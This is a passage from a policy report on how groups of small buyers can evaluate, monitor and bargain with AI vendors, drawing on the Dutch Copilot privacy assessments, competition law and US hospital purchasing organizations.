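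Even in finance, the law makes an exception for microenterprises, the smallest firms, which may agree with the vendor to delegate their audit rights to an independent auditor the vendor appoints. This spares them a cost they could hardly afford, but it lets the vendor choose who inspects it, and small deployers of AI would be tempted to accept the same arrangement.

An audit can uncover things that a questionnaire won't, but auditors see only a sample. Suppose a vendor skips the required tests for 5 percent of its updates. If the auditors pick 25 updates at random, they have about a 28 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If they pick 60, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

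The vendor also has some influence over the process. Amazon gave the banks' auditors training sessions before the 2023 audit. According to AWS, it also checked the German insurers' audit report for factual accuracy before the auditors finalized it. Both steps are reasonable, since auditors need to understand the system and can make mistakes. But only the participants and their regulators see the results, and the public accounts come largely from Amazon and Google, so an outsider can't tell how tough these audits are or what the vendors changed because of them.

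Time and staff are bigger obstacles for small buyers. According to AWS, the group's 2024 audit of Amazon ran from February to December, with all fieldwork on site at two locations. An AI product could change several times in those eleven months. Unlike a large bank, a town of 800 people also has no auditors of its own to send.

Cloud audits deal mainly with security and controls, so an audit of an AI vendor would have to go further. It could start with the vendor's answers to the questionnaire. If the vendor had written that its chatbot was 90 percent accurate, the auditors could ask for the test's questions, answers and date, along with the results of every other run. A day of checking these records might be more useful to a town than months of auditing encryption.

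### Tests on members' data

Testing a product on real cases shows how well it works, which an audit of procedures can't do. The tester needs a working copy of the product and cases with known outcomes. But hospitals can't freely share patients' records, and a developer may not want to share a model that somebody could copy. A secure computing environment lets them run a test without the hospital giving the developer its records or the developer giving the hospital its model.

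In 2025 the Coalition for Health AI certified its first testing arrangement of this sort, run by the company BeeKeeperAI. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes how it was meant to work for models that deal with chronic heart failure:

1. Two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, put together a master set of patient data.
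2. A developer says which parts of the data its model needs, and the schools prepare that subset.
3. The developer supplies the model and the schools supply the data through BeeKeeperAI's software, EscrowAI, which acts as a secure go-between. In systems of this type, both usually arrive encrypted, and the computer unlocks them only in a protected area that neither side can look into.
4. The model runs on the patients' records. The usual next step is to compare its outputs with what really happened to the patients and release only summary figures, such as the share of cases it caught.
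5. The vendor decides whether and when to publish the results in the coalition's registry.

Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said that testing a simple model might take a week or two and would not be very expensive. The developer pays, and the price depends on the data, the time and the model's complexity. The test is stronger evidence than a brochure because it uses real patients' data and the developer can't quietly pick the easiest patients after seeing the results.

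Test results are weaker evidence if the vendor can choose which ones to publish. If a mediocre model has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test by luck, it has about a 76 percent chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. The vendor could then publish only the best result, and a hospital that reads the registry would see the pass and never learn about the failures. To prevent this, the testing body could register each test before it starts and report that it took place, whatever the result.

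Vendors may also decline to submit their models. No models were being tested or lined up for testing when the arrangement was announced. Blum said a company already starting to sell its product might not want another validation, because the results could cause it trouble. Such products may be the ones that most need an outside test. Mount Sinai, one of the two data suppliers, was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI, so it had a financial interest in attracting developers.

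The arrangement could not test a model on a buyer's own patients either, so each hospital would still have had to find its own way to run a local test.

Members of a pooled body could instead supply the data, commission the test and see every result themselves. If some members already use a product, the pool may need nothing more from the vendor, since those members have a running copy. A member could run old cases through it, or let it score new patients silently, and send only the totals to the pool. The vendor could still object if its contract bars customers from publishing test results, as some software licenses do. A buyer should check for that clause before signing.

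Testing on made-up cases avoids the problem of patient privacy. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, launched a project in which clinicians compare AI products in simulated clinical settings. The first round was to cover nine models from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to CIO Dive. Clinicians would rate outputs such as draft reports and lists of possible diagnoses, and the project would publish a ranking that hospitals outside the group could also use. Some ratings depend on taste, such as whether a report reads well. A small hospital could use the ranking to make a shortlist, but the top-ranked model might still do badly on that hospital's reports.

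A vendor can also defeat any repeated test more subtly, by preparing for it. It can train its model on the questions if it knows them, or give the testers a better version than it sells if it knows when they are coming. The pooled body can keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. It can also run the test through an ordinary member's account, so the vendor doesn't know which requests come from testers.

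### Monitoring after deployment

Some faults are too rare for any affordable test to find. Suppose software that writes up doctors' visits leaves out a serious allergy once in 5,000 notes, and a hospital produces 1,000 notes a month. The error would happen about once every five months. If staff notice and report one such error in ten, the hospital would file a report roughly every four years and would probably treat it as a one-off. Forty hospitals of the same size would together file about ten reports a year, enough for someone to see a pattern.

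Members' staff have to monitor the systems by noticing and recording errors, while a central team compares the reports. In November 2026 ECRI, an American nonprofit that runs a reporting network for problems with medical devices, announced two projects of this kind. It has a contract from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, and is looking for hospitals to take part. It has also extended its reporting network to AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, so it's too early to know whether small hospitals will take part.

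Problem reports can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is. Fifty reports about one product and five about another may only mean that ten times as many hospitals use the first, or that its users are more careful about reporting. To compare the two, the body also needs to know how often members use each product. Measuring performance over time would provide this information, but hospitals would have to collect data even when nothing seems wrong.

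Schabacker also doubted that having a clinician look over the AI's work gives much protection by itself. If a radiologist glances at an X-ray that the AI has already read, the hospital doesn't learn how often that glance catches a serious mistake. It would have to check, for example by having a second radiologist reread a sample. Hospitals should also decide in advance who may switch a device off and who may turn it back on, because a warning from a pooled body is of little use if nobody at the hospital has that authority.

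A vendor can weaken monitoring by withholding the product's logs, blaming each error on the user, or releasing a new version and declaring the old reports out of date. The European Central Bank's guidance on cloud services suggests a way to partly address this. According to Jones Day, the bank advises banks to use independent monitoring tools in addition to the provider's own, and to keep staff who can interpret the results. A small hospital would struggle to do either by itself, but a pooled body could do both for its members.

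The FDA project also leaves gaps that pooled bodies might fill. It deals with medical devices, so it excludes a town's chatbot and would exclude much of the software hospitals use for scheduling and billing.

### When the vendor doesn't know either

All five kinds of evidence are harder to obtain when the vendor didn't build the model its product runs on. Kuehnert and colleagues found that many vendors build on models such as GPT-4 and can't answer questions about the training data, its licensing or the model's inner workings because they can't see them. Some used the FactSheet to mark where their responsibility ended, and others described themselves as integrators who combine other companies' technology.

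Even if a hospital has the right to audit every file its vendor holds, the vendor can't open the upstream developer's files unless its own contract with the developer allows it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) covers these embedded dependencies and tracking where data came from. A hospital can demand both, but a small vendor may have no more influence over OpenAI than the hospital does.

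Pooling helps with part of the problem because many products run on the same few models. For that reason, several people in the FactSheet study suggested giving vendors a standard option for each common model. If 30 products run on three models, a pooled body can keep three files of known facts and test results instead of asking 30 vendors the same questions. Each vendor would only have to name the model and version it uses, and report when it switches.

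With that information, the body could also work out where some faults come from. If a town's chatbot invents a parking rule, for example, the body can buy direct access to the underlying model and ask it the same question with the same documents. If the model answers correctly, the fault probably lies in the vendor's instructions or in the way the product finds documents, and the vendor can fix it. If the model also invents a rule, the vendor may need to add a check or change models. The comparison is inexpensive but imperfect, since the vendor may use different settings.

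The table separates what a body could learn about an underlying model from outside from what it would need the developer's help to learn.

| Question | What the body can do from outside | What needs the developer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model handle members' tasks? | Ask typical questions and grade the answers | Nothing, if its terms permit testing |
| Has it changed since the last test? | Repeat the same questions and compare the answers | A record of changes and advance notice of new ones |
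| Had it already seen the test questions? | Write new ones and see whether its score drops | A search of the training data |
| Does it treat groups of people differently? | Change a name or other detail and compare the answers | Information about which groups the training data left out |
| Can users get harmful answers out of it? | Try known tricks, where the terms allow it | Tests with the outer safety filters switched off |
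| Why does it make a certain mistake? | Vary the question to see what triggers the mistake | Access to the model's internal workings |

Outside tests can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. If a body asks 300 questions and finds no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Such tests are often enough for a town choosing between two chatbots, because it mainly needs to know which one makes fewer mistakes on the town's own questions. A hospital that has already committed to a product needs more, because it has to know whether the next version will have the same faults, and only the developer can tell it what will change.

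## When a group of buyers can make a vendor change its product

When a hospital finds a fault in an AI product, usually only the vendor can fix it, so the hospital needs leverage over the vendor. Buyers who ask for a repair the vendor has already scheduled can get it without any leverage.

A group of buyers can get leverage over a vendor in four ways. It can publish what it found, which may lose the vendor sales to organizations outside the group. It can refuse to buy the product, or stop using it. It can write a requirement into the contract that a court can enforce. Or it can point to a law that bars members from using the product as it stands. Groups can combine these methods. For example, a published finding gives members a reason to refuse the product, and a contract term makes it harder for the vendor to undo a concession.

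### When a change costs the vendor less than losing its customers

Suppose a group asks for a change that would cost the vendor C. Let M be the total margin the vendor expects to earn from the group's members (their payments minus the cost of serving them), and let p be the chance that they would really leave if the vendor refused. A vendor that cares only about profit makes the change when

C < p × M.

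Suppose a vendor earns $50,000 in margin from each of 200 buyers, or $10 million in total, and the change they want would cost $3 million. If the chance of leaving is 10 percent, the vendor expects to lose $1 million by refusing, so it refuses. At 40 percent, it expects to lose $4 million, so it makes the change. If only one buyer wants the change, the same 40 percent chance of leaving means an expected loss of only $20,000, so the vendor refuses.

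Two hundred unconnected buyers who are each 40 percent likely to leave also put $4 million at risk, so a well-informed vendor should already be worried about them. A group helps partly by settling on one demand, since the vendor can't make 200 different repairs for $3 million. It also lets the vendor see the threat before the customers leave. Some members will learn about the fault only from the group, which raises p.

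Switching costs often keep p low. Suppose a hospital expects a fault to cost it $60,000 over the three years left on its contract, and moving to another product would cost $100,000 in training and data transfer. The hospital will stay, and the vendor can probably work that out. If the group shares the work of moving and cuts the cost to $40,000, leaving becomes worthwhile. Doubling p helps the group as much as doubling its membership, and may be easier.

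Bundling makes leaving harder still, because the AI comes with software the buyer can't do without. In *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend* (van Gameren, 2026), a reader asked why Hogeschool Rotterdam, a Dutch college, allowed only Microsoft's Copilot when other AI tools did better on privacy. The college's IT director told van Gameren that it first offered Copilot because it came with the college's Microsoft 365 package. Default settings also help the vendor. Microsoft had been logging its enterprise users into Copilot automatically since mid-September 2024, according to Privacy-Web (2025).

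A vendor can also pay members to stay. Suppose half of the 200 buyers each accept a $5,000 discount in return for promising not to leave. The discounts cost the vendor $500,000, and the other 100 buyers put $2 million at risk. Refusing to change the product would then cost the vendor an expected $2.5 million, which is less than the $3 million the change would cost. Members have a reason to accept the discount, because they will still benefit from the change if the other buyers win it.

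A change that suits all of a vendor's customers is easier to win than a special version for the group. If the $3 million repair also brings in $1.5 million of margin from other customers who wanted it, its net cost is $1.5 million, and a 15 percent chance that the group will leave is enough to justify it. A special version is separate software that the vendor has to maintain for as long as the group uses it. But if the vendor makes money from the practice the group dislikes, such as using customers' data to improve other products, ending it for everybody could cost far more than making an exception for 200 buyers.

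### How Dutch buyers bargained over Microsoft 365 Copilot

Two Dutch public bodies have tried collective bargaining with some of the world's largest software companies. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. SLM, an office in the Ministry of Justice, manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Both rely on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the analysis of risks to personal data that European law requires before high-risk processing. A shared DPIA covers the product, and each institution then has to assess how it uses that product.

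The Dutch government had already won changes this way. After a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft Office in 2018, Microsoft agreed to new privacy terms with the government, and in November 2019 it announced that it would offer similar terms to its commercial customers worldwide.

Google was next. A DPIA of Google Workspace, Google's office software, found ten high risks in 2020, eight of which remained in early 2021. One problem was that Google regarded itself as the controller of data about how people used the software, meaning that Google decided what to do with those data. The Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using Workspace unless Google solved the problems before the new school year. In July 2021 Google agreed to act as a processor instead, which restricts it to using the data for purposes agreed with the customer. Leaving Workspace during the summer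 holidays would have been very hard for many schools, so their threat to leave might not have worried Google much on its own, but the regulator's deadline made it more believable.

SURF set up its own team for this work, SURF Vendor Compliance, in January 2024. The team had ten employees, while Microsoft had 221,000 (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025, *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*). SURF's more than 120 members decide which products the team assesses, and it publishes every DPIA. Its conclusions are advice, so each institution decides for itself whether to use the product.

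Microsoft 365 Copilot was one of the team's first large cases. This paid assistant writes and summarizes text inside programs such as Word and Outlook and can draw on an organization's internal files. In a DPIA published on 17 December 2024, the Dutch consultancy Privacy Company found four high risks and, according to Computable, seven groups of smaller ones.

SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government departments, attributes the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processed personal data. People could not fully exercise their right to see the data Microsoft held about them. Organizations could not ensure that personal data were accurate, and knew too little about the data Microsoft said it needed to run the service. SLM had contacted Microsoft repeatedly and suggested solutions, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. SLM concluded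 that departments could not yet use Copilot lawfully, though contained pilots could continue.

SURF was blunter and advised institutions to refuse the permission that staff and students need to use Copilot, as Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reported. But SURF also promised to withdraw this advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks. That promise matters for the condition above because a vendor would gain nothing by giving in if buyers would stay away regardless.

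Microsoft then sent SLM a letter with a deadline of 4 April 2025. Belghmidi published the text on Microsoft's website as *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. The table compares Microsoft's commitments with the later results. Diagnostic data are records of how the software runs and how people use it.

| Concern | Microsoft's commitment for 4 April 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| How long Microsoft keeps personal data in diagnostic records | At most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Still 18 months in May 2026, a medium risk |
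| What people receive when they ask for their data | Work on a better format and publish a reading guide | Microsoft explained why some fields were empty; now a low risk |
| Which data the service sends to Microsoft | Describe the types, purposes and usual storage times in more detail | Microsoft expanded its documentation; now a low risk |
| Wrong statements about people in Copilot's answers | Discuss an industry standard and explore ways for customers to check accuracy | Microsoft announced changes to the interface; still a medium risk |

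Microsoft was fairly specific about documents and data storage, but on accuracy it mostly promised to discuss, investigate and share insights. It could keep those promises without changing any of Copilot's answers. Microsoft stated in the letter that its aim was "to enable SLM to advise positively to its constituents," so it evidently thought SLM's advice affected sales.

In *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz, Microsoft's public sector lead, wrote that the company had put its solutions in place before the deadline, in a way that would benefit all its commercial customers. The Dutch assessors still found two medium and nine low risks in September 2025, according to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). Two of the four high risks had become medium and two low. Some of the low ratings depended on institutions taking precautions, such as blocking Copilot's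 access to Bing.

One medium risk was the 18-month retention period, which Microsoft had offered and the assessors considered excessive. The negotiation therefore produced a published limit that applied to everybody, but not the shorter period the assessors wanted. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, pointed out that a customer could shorten the period by deleting a user's account or leaving Microsoft 365. But few institutions will delete a professor's account to remove old usage records.

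The other medium risk concerned the model's output. In one test, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them. Microsoft promised to change the interface so that users would be more likely to check answers. It kept the details confidential and had not introduced the changes when the assessors finished their update.

Microsoft had also added a "Workplace Harms" filter, meant to stop Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their workplace communications. According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), Microsoft developed the filter in dialogue with outside works councils, which represent companies' employees. But it published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and the Dutch assessors wanted customers to be able to adjust it or switch it off. A pooled body's members could face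 the same conflict, since a filter that protects one hospital's staff might hide something another hospital needs to see.

After the September update, SURF no longer advised against Copilot but recommended that institutions use it with restraint and weigh the risks of each use. It also asked institutions using Copilot to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data, which could give it evidence for the next round.

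That round ended in May 2026 with the same two medium risks and the same advice. Microsoft announced the result under a headline that deployment in the public sector "remains possible." SURF published a statement under a headline that the risks "remain orange despite improvements" (linked in Kuipers, 2026, *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*). Both headlines are accurate, but a college administrator who read only one could get the wrong idea.

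### What the Dutch result proves

The order of events suggests that the Dutch buyers had leverage. Microsoft had made no concrete commitments when SLM wrote its memo, but after the DPIA and the negative advice came out, it made several with a deadline. Other buyers and regulators were also pressing Microsoft at the time. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse was in the middle of a three-year negotiation over Microsoft 365, so some of the new documentation might have appeared anyway.

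Most of what the Dutch won was also cheap to provide. A company like Microsoft can write clearer documentation for very little money and give the same documents to every customer. C in the condition was therefore small, so even a modest threat could have been enough. The case is much weaker evidence that buyers can obtain an expensive change, such as retraining a model.

European law helped the buyers in a way that American towns can't easily copy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that gives personal data to Microsoft stays responsible for that data. A Dutch university that ignored the DPIA would have had a legal problem of its own, which made the buyers' refusal more believable. The law also limited what the group could ask for. Copilot's mistakes about people fell within the DPIA because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a town chatbot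 that invents a parking rule probably doesn't create a data protection problem.

SLM also began assessing Copilot's effects on other fundamental rights, although the EU's AI Act did not require this for the service. It stopped partway through because the method did not suit a general-purpose AI system. A pooled body that wants to bargain over accuracy or unequal treatment will need tests, and preferably legal duties, that cover them.

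Timing also helped, because Copilot was a paid addition that most institutions had not yet started to use, so refusing it meant carrying on as before. Leaving a product already in use is much harder. The Dutch tax authority was moving 40,000 workplaces to Microsoft 365 and found no fully integrated European alternative, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In the short term, its only other choice was to keep its outdated system. Even so, it stopped the rollout in the public cloud in July 2026 after sharp criticism (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst stopt uitrol Microsoft 365 in de publieke cloud*).

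A small hospital will usually have the most leverage before it signs a contract, so a pooled body should probably schedule its tests to produce findings before then. Even a good test is of limited use if its findings arrive a month after 40 hospitals have signed five-year contracts.

The Dutch group's unity has also weakened as demand for AI has grown. In September 2026 the University of Twente announced a Copilot pilot for 250 employees despite SURF's remaining concerns. Its chief information security officer told Kuipers that it was better to provide AI safely than to hold it back, and pointed to the thorough existing assessment. The university had its own model, but making it big enough for everybody would have cost too much. SURF's softer advice permits such a pilot, so Twente didn't go against the group. But as more institutions come to depend on Copilot, future threats to refuse it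 become less believable.

Even a public agency that has chosen a European product may go back to Microsoft. In 2026, the Dutch benefits agency UWV replaced Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, with a pilot of Microsoft's simpler Copilot Chat. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen*, the responsible minister, Vijlbrief (2026), told parliament that the pilot was temporary, ran under existing contracts and excluded personal data. He acknowledged that temporary use could grow into lasting dependence, and said that UWV was also exploring European alternatives.

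An alternative that members already have would raise p more than letters of complaint would. SURF (2026) announced that its members in vocational and higher education will get access to SURF AI, a shared AI infrastructure, from January 2027. If it works well, institutions can refuse Copilot and still offer their staff AI. If it is slow or lacks features people want, it will put little pressure on Microsoft.

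SURF has also used its method on a much smaller vendor, the Dutch company AFAS. It found fourteen high risks in AFAS's personnel and payroll software, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF*. AFAS promised to deal with them before the end of 2026, but the repairs will remain unconfirmed until SURF checks them, which it plans to do early in 2027. SURF's members are probably a larger share of AFAS's business than of Microsoft's, which may make AFAS quicker to agree. SURF did not tell members to stop using the software in the meantime, so AFAS made its promise without facing a boycott.

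Small organizations outside the negotiation also benefited. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, turned SLM's findings into advice on steps such as limiting prompt storage and labeling sensitive files. A small American college that uses Copilot has no leverage over Microsoft, but it also gets the clearer documentation that SURF and SLM secured, if Microsoft really did extend it to all commercial customers.

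Microsoft also gained a selling point, and in its May 2026 announcement it described Copilot as the only AI solution in the Netherlands that had been through a full DPIA. A cautious buyer could prefer Copilot for that reason, even over a safer product that nobody had assessed. A pooled body can reduce this problem by testing competing products in the same round, although that costs more.

### When the vendor changes the terms again

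A vendor can later weaken a term that buyers fought for. Microsoft's data protection addendum, part of its standard contract, covers subprocessors, which are other companies that handle customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. They can include the developer of a language model. On 22 May 2026 Microsoft published a new version of the addendum. It still promises at least six months' notice before a new subprocessor gets access to customers' data, but only 30 days if the subprocessor supports AI, according to PPC Land (2026), which quotes the clause.

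The change is less drastic than it appears from those two numbers, because customers can keep a new AI subprocessor switched off until at least six months after the notice. A customer that reads the notice and knows which setting to change has about as much time as before, but one that misses it may have another company handling its data after a month. A town with a part-time mayor and no IT staff is more likely to miss it than a bank. A pooled body could watch for these notices and send members instructions the same day, which would be cheap and require no leverage.

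A customer that rejects the new subprocessor can cancel without penalty, but if the product is part of a suite, it may have to cancel the entire suite. For a Microsoft 365 customer, that could mean giving up email and shared files because of one AI supplier. Few customers could realistically use this right to cancel, so it hardly raises p.

AI suppliers and models change faster than ordinary software suppliers, so Microsoft had a practical reason to shorten the notice period for them. But notice of new subprocessors was one of seven deficiencies in the Hessian commissioner's negotiation, which ended in November 2025. Microsoft committed then to six months' notice for most subprocessors, and about six months later it created the shorter period for AI. If a vendor can do this after negotiating with a regulator, a friendly letter to forty hospitals is unlikely to bind it for long.

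Microsoft updated the addendum again as of 1 November 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *Microsoft 365*, a German legal commentary that discusses a new notification clause. Buyers therefore need to check the current wording instead of relying on the May version. A group can also ask that its negotiated terms stay in force until the contract ends, whatever the vendor later publishes for other customers. Standard clauses that many agencies can reuse would make this easier to ask for.

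### Whether small buyers' money matters to the largest developers

Microsoft's AI business was taking in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year in April 2026, according to PPC Land. At that rate, the $10 million in the example is less than two and a half hours of revenue. When Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses in 2023, it charged $30 per user per month. At that price, a town with five users would bring in $1,800 a year, Twente's 250 users $90,000, and a million public employees $360 million. A national public sector spending that much can get a meeting with a senior executive, but a dozen towns probably can't.

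A large developer may delay a change even if it would save more than it costs. It has a limited number of engineers, and it will put them on a project that earns $40 million before a change that costs $3 million and saves $4 million. The change that small buyers want therefore competes with the developer's other projects. The simple condition leaves this out, because it treats the change as worth making for a vendor of any size.

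Buyers have even less leverage over an upstream developer. Suppose the vendor in the example pays a developer $1 million to use its model. If all 200 buyers leave, the vendor loses $10 million in margin and the developer loses at most $1 million in revenue. The developer could lose less, because some buyers may move to another product that runs on the same model.

A vendor may have a better chance of influencing the model's developer than the vendor's customers do. A vendor can often replace the model inside its product much more easily than a hospital can replace its record system, so the vendor's threat to switch is more credible. Small deployers would usually do better to ask their vendor for things it controls, such as clearer instructions to the model, an extra check on its answers, a choice of models or the option to stay on an older version. OpenAI is unlikely to retrain a model at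 their request.

Publishing a finding may also influence a large developer more than the members' money does. If 40 small hospitals show that a product leaves allergies out of patients' notes, much larger hospitals will read the report too, and M then includes the margin from every customer who might take it seriously. But the finding has to be right, because a vendor will point to any careless test, and large buyers will then have a reason to ignore the next report.

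### What competition law allows

Hospitals in the same city compete for patients and staff, so competition law limits what they may agree on. Towns compete much less, and schools vary in how much they compete. The law generally allows buyers to negotiate together for better terms, as long as they don't have too much market power and don't use the group as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up customers.

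The leading American case on buying groups is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing, and the member sued, arguing that the expulsion was a boycott and automatically illegal. The Court disagreed, holding that a court must normally weigh the good and bad effects of such an expulsion, unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. It also recognized that buying together can make a market more competitive, for example by letting small retailers get the same savings as large ones.

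That dispute was about a cooperative and its own member, so it does not settle when buyers may jointly refuse a vendor's product. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is closer to what a pooled evaluation body might do. A manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its burner a seal of approval, using tests that were not objective and that competing manufacturers could influence. It also alleged that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. Since the 1985 decision, courts are less likely to condemn such a refusal automatically, but a vendor that fails a pooled body's test could still bring a similar complaint. The body would be safer if it published its criteria, let the vendor answer the findings and kept the vendor's competitors out of the decision.

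Under a 1996 policy statement that is no longer in effect, the US federal antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a joint purchasing arrangement among hospitals if it passed two tests. The group had to account for less than 35 percent of sales of the product in the relevant market. The jointly bought products also had to cost each competing member less than 20 percent of its revenue, because competitors who share most of their costs can more easily coordinate their prices. A hospital with revenue of $30 million that spends $50,000 on an AI product would be spending about 0.2 percent of its revenue, so a group buying AI would rarely have failed the second test.

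The Justice Department withdrew the statement in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The withdrawals did not make joint purchasing illegal, and *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* still applies. But a small group that could once have checked its case against two percentages now has to pay a lawyer to assess it. American towns have some extra protection because a 1984 federal law bars antitrust damages against local governments, though courts can still order them to stop violating antitrust law.

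The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to raise competition concerns if the members together have no more than 15 percent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Members may negotiate together and then each buy separately. If they threaten during negotiations to walk away or stop buying for a while unless they get better terms, the Commission does not usually treat the threat as illegal in itself. Buyers who secretly coordinate what they will each offer a supplier, without negotiating as a group, risk being treated as a cartel.

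The same guidelines treat shared standards more favourably when anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to comply. A group of hospitals could therefore agree on a test for allergy errors and publish the results with little legal risk. The risk would be much greater if they also agreed to punish any hospital that bought a failing product.

Government buyers may be outside these rules. In the *FENIN* case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2006 that bodies running Spain's public health service were not acting as businesses when they bought supplies for it, so competition law did not cover those purchases. SLM can probably rely on similar reasoning when it negotiates for ministries, but a group of private clinics can't.

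Private buyers face a trade-off between legal safety and leverage. Advice that every member may ignore is about the safest form of joint action, but it gives the group little leverage because the vendor knows that members may ignore it. Binding every member to a boycott would increase both the leverage and the legal risk. A joint tender is a possible compromise. Members that want a product agree to buy it from the winning bidder, and vendors must meet the group's testing requirements to bid. A vendor that refuses cannot win the contract, and members that would rather buy on their own can stay out.

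## Hospital group purchasing organizations and their record on price and quality

American hospitals have bought supplies together for more than a century, so they offer the longest record of what small buyers can get from vendors as a group. Their group purchasing organizations (GPOs) negotiate contracts for everything from cotton balls to pacemakers. Almost every hospital buys through at least one, according to trade association figures in *Group Purchasing Organizations* (2014), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). More than 600 GPOs were active at the time, and members of the five largest spent $130.7 billion through them in 2012. If this buying power brought hospitals safer or better-tested products as well as lower prices, a pooled body for AI might do the same for its members.

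### From bid to refund

A GPO neither buys nor sells the products. It negotiates a contract with a vendor, and each member then decides whether to buy under it. The five largest GPOs told GAO that they generally work in three phases:

1. The GPO publishes a request for proposals, with minimum requirements for vendors.
2. Its staff score the bids on price and on other criteria, such as quality and the vendor's ability to supply enough. Committees of doctors, nurses and pharmacists from member hospitals advise them.
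3. The GPO negotiates terms and awards the contract, typically for three years. Most products have at least two vendors on contract. A vendor that loses can ask why and file a grievance.

Some contracts reward loyalty, for example by giving a bigger discount to hospitals that buy at least 80 percent of a group of products from one vendor. Others run longer because switching is disruptive. One GPO signed a seven-year contract for laboratory analyzers and the chemicals they use.

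The vendor pays the GPO a percentage of each sale. If a hospital buys $100,000 of infusion pumps under a contract with a 3 percent fee, the vendor pays the GPO $3,000. A GPO that passes on 70 percent of its fees would keep $900 and give $2,100 to the hospital or to the GPO's owners, who are often hospitals.

If the GPO had bargained the price down to $90,000, the hospital would have paid $10,000 less, but the GPO would have kept only $810, which is $90 less than it kept at the higher price. Some of the experts GAO interviewed thought this gave GPOs a reason to tolerate high prices. Others replied that GPOs compete for members, and a hospital that spends $20 million a year on these terms is worth $180,000 a year to its GPO. The GPO therefore has a good reason to keep the hospital happy, although changing GPOs also costs the hospital money.

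### What the 3 percent rule limits

These fees would be illegal without an exemption, because the federal anti-kickback law forbids payments meant to influence purchases that Medicare and other federal health programs may pay for. Congress exempted GPO fees in 1986, expecting bulk discounts to reduce costs, and the health department added detailed conditions in 1991.

The current conditions, listed in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), require a GPO to have a written agreement with each member. The agreement must either state that vendors will pay the GPO no more than 3 percent of the purchase price, or specify the amount, or at least the maximum, that each vendor will pay. At least once a year, the GPO must also tell each hospital in writing how much it received from each vendor on that hospital's purchases.

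A GPO can charge a fee above 3 percent if the agreement discloses the figure. One of the five GPOs charged 11.12 percent on some generic drugs sold under its own brand, including a fee for using the brand. Such fees seem to be unusual, since all five told GAO that 3 percent was their most common fee, and their averages were around 1 to 2 percent. The rule doesn't limit the total a GPO may collect or require anyone to check the products.

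In 2012 the five GPOs collected about $2.3 billion from vendors, 20 percent more than in 2008 after adjusting for inflation. They passed on $1.6 billion, or nearly 70 percent, to customers or owners, though the share ranged from 38 to 100 percent among the GPOs. Administrative fees from vendors made up about 92 percent of the GPOs' revenue, and fees from members made up 3.3 percent.

Hospitals must subtract the refunds from the costs they report to Medicare, but government auditors found in 2005 that some had not. After GAO raised the matter again, Medicare told its auditors in December 2015 to check for these refunds, as GAO later recorded.

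Whether the fees raise prices is much harder to establish. GAO found only one study with data on the question. That 2011 study, by Litan, Singer and Birkenbach, concluded that hospitals would pay less if Congress ended the exemption. An association of medical device manufacturers, whose members pay such fees, funded the purchase of the data.

Hospitals sometimes pay for this kind of help directly. A subsidiary of one large GPO charged customers $50,000 a year for an online system that let them compare supply prices and negotiate their own contracts, and it reported that 600 hospitals used the system in its first year. A pooled evaluation body could also charge subscriptions, though a 25-bed hospital would probably need a much lower price.

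### What hospitals save

In a 2002 pilot study, GAO found that GPO prices were often higher than those hospitals negotiated for themselves. Critics objected that the study covered few products and left out the work a GPO saves its members.

*The Impact of Group Purchasing Organizations on Healthcare-Product Supply Chains* (Hu, Schwarz and Uhan, 2011), funded by Purdue University, uses game theory to show how a hospital could pay a higher price and still have a lower total cost. In the model, a manufacturer announces its volume discounts, a GPO then sets a contract price, and each hospital chooses among the GPO, the manufacturer and a rival source with a fixed price. Hospitals try to minimize their total cost, which includes the cost of arranging the contract. The paper cites an estimate that arranging a contract costs $3,116 directly and $1,749 through a GPO. The estimate comes from case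 studies by Novation, itself a large GPO.

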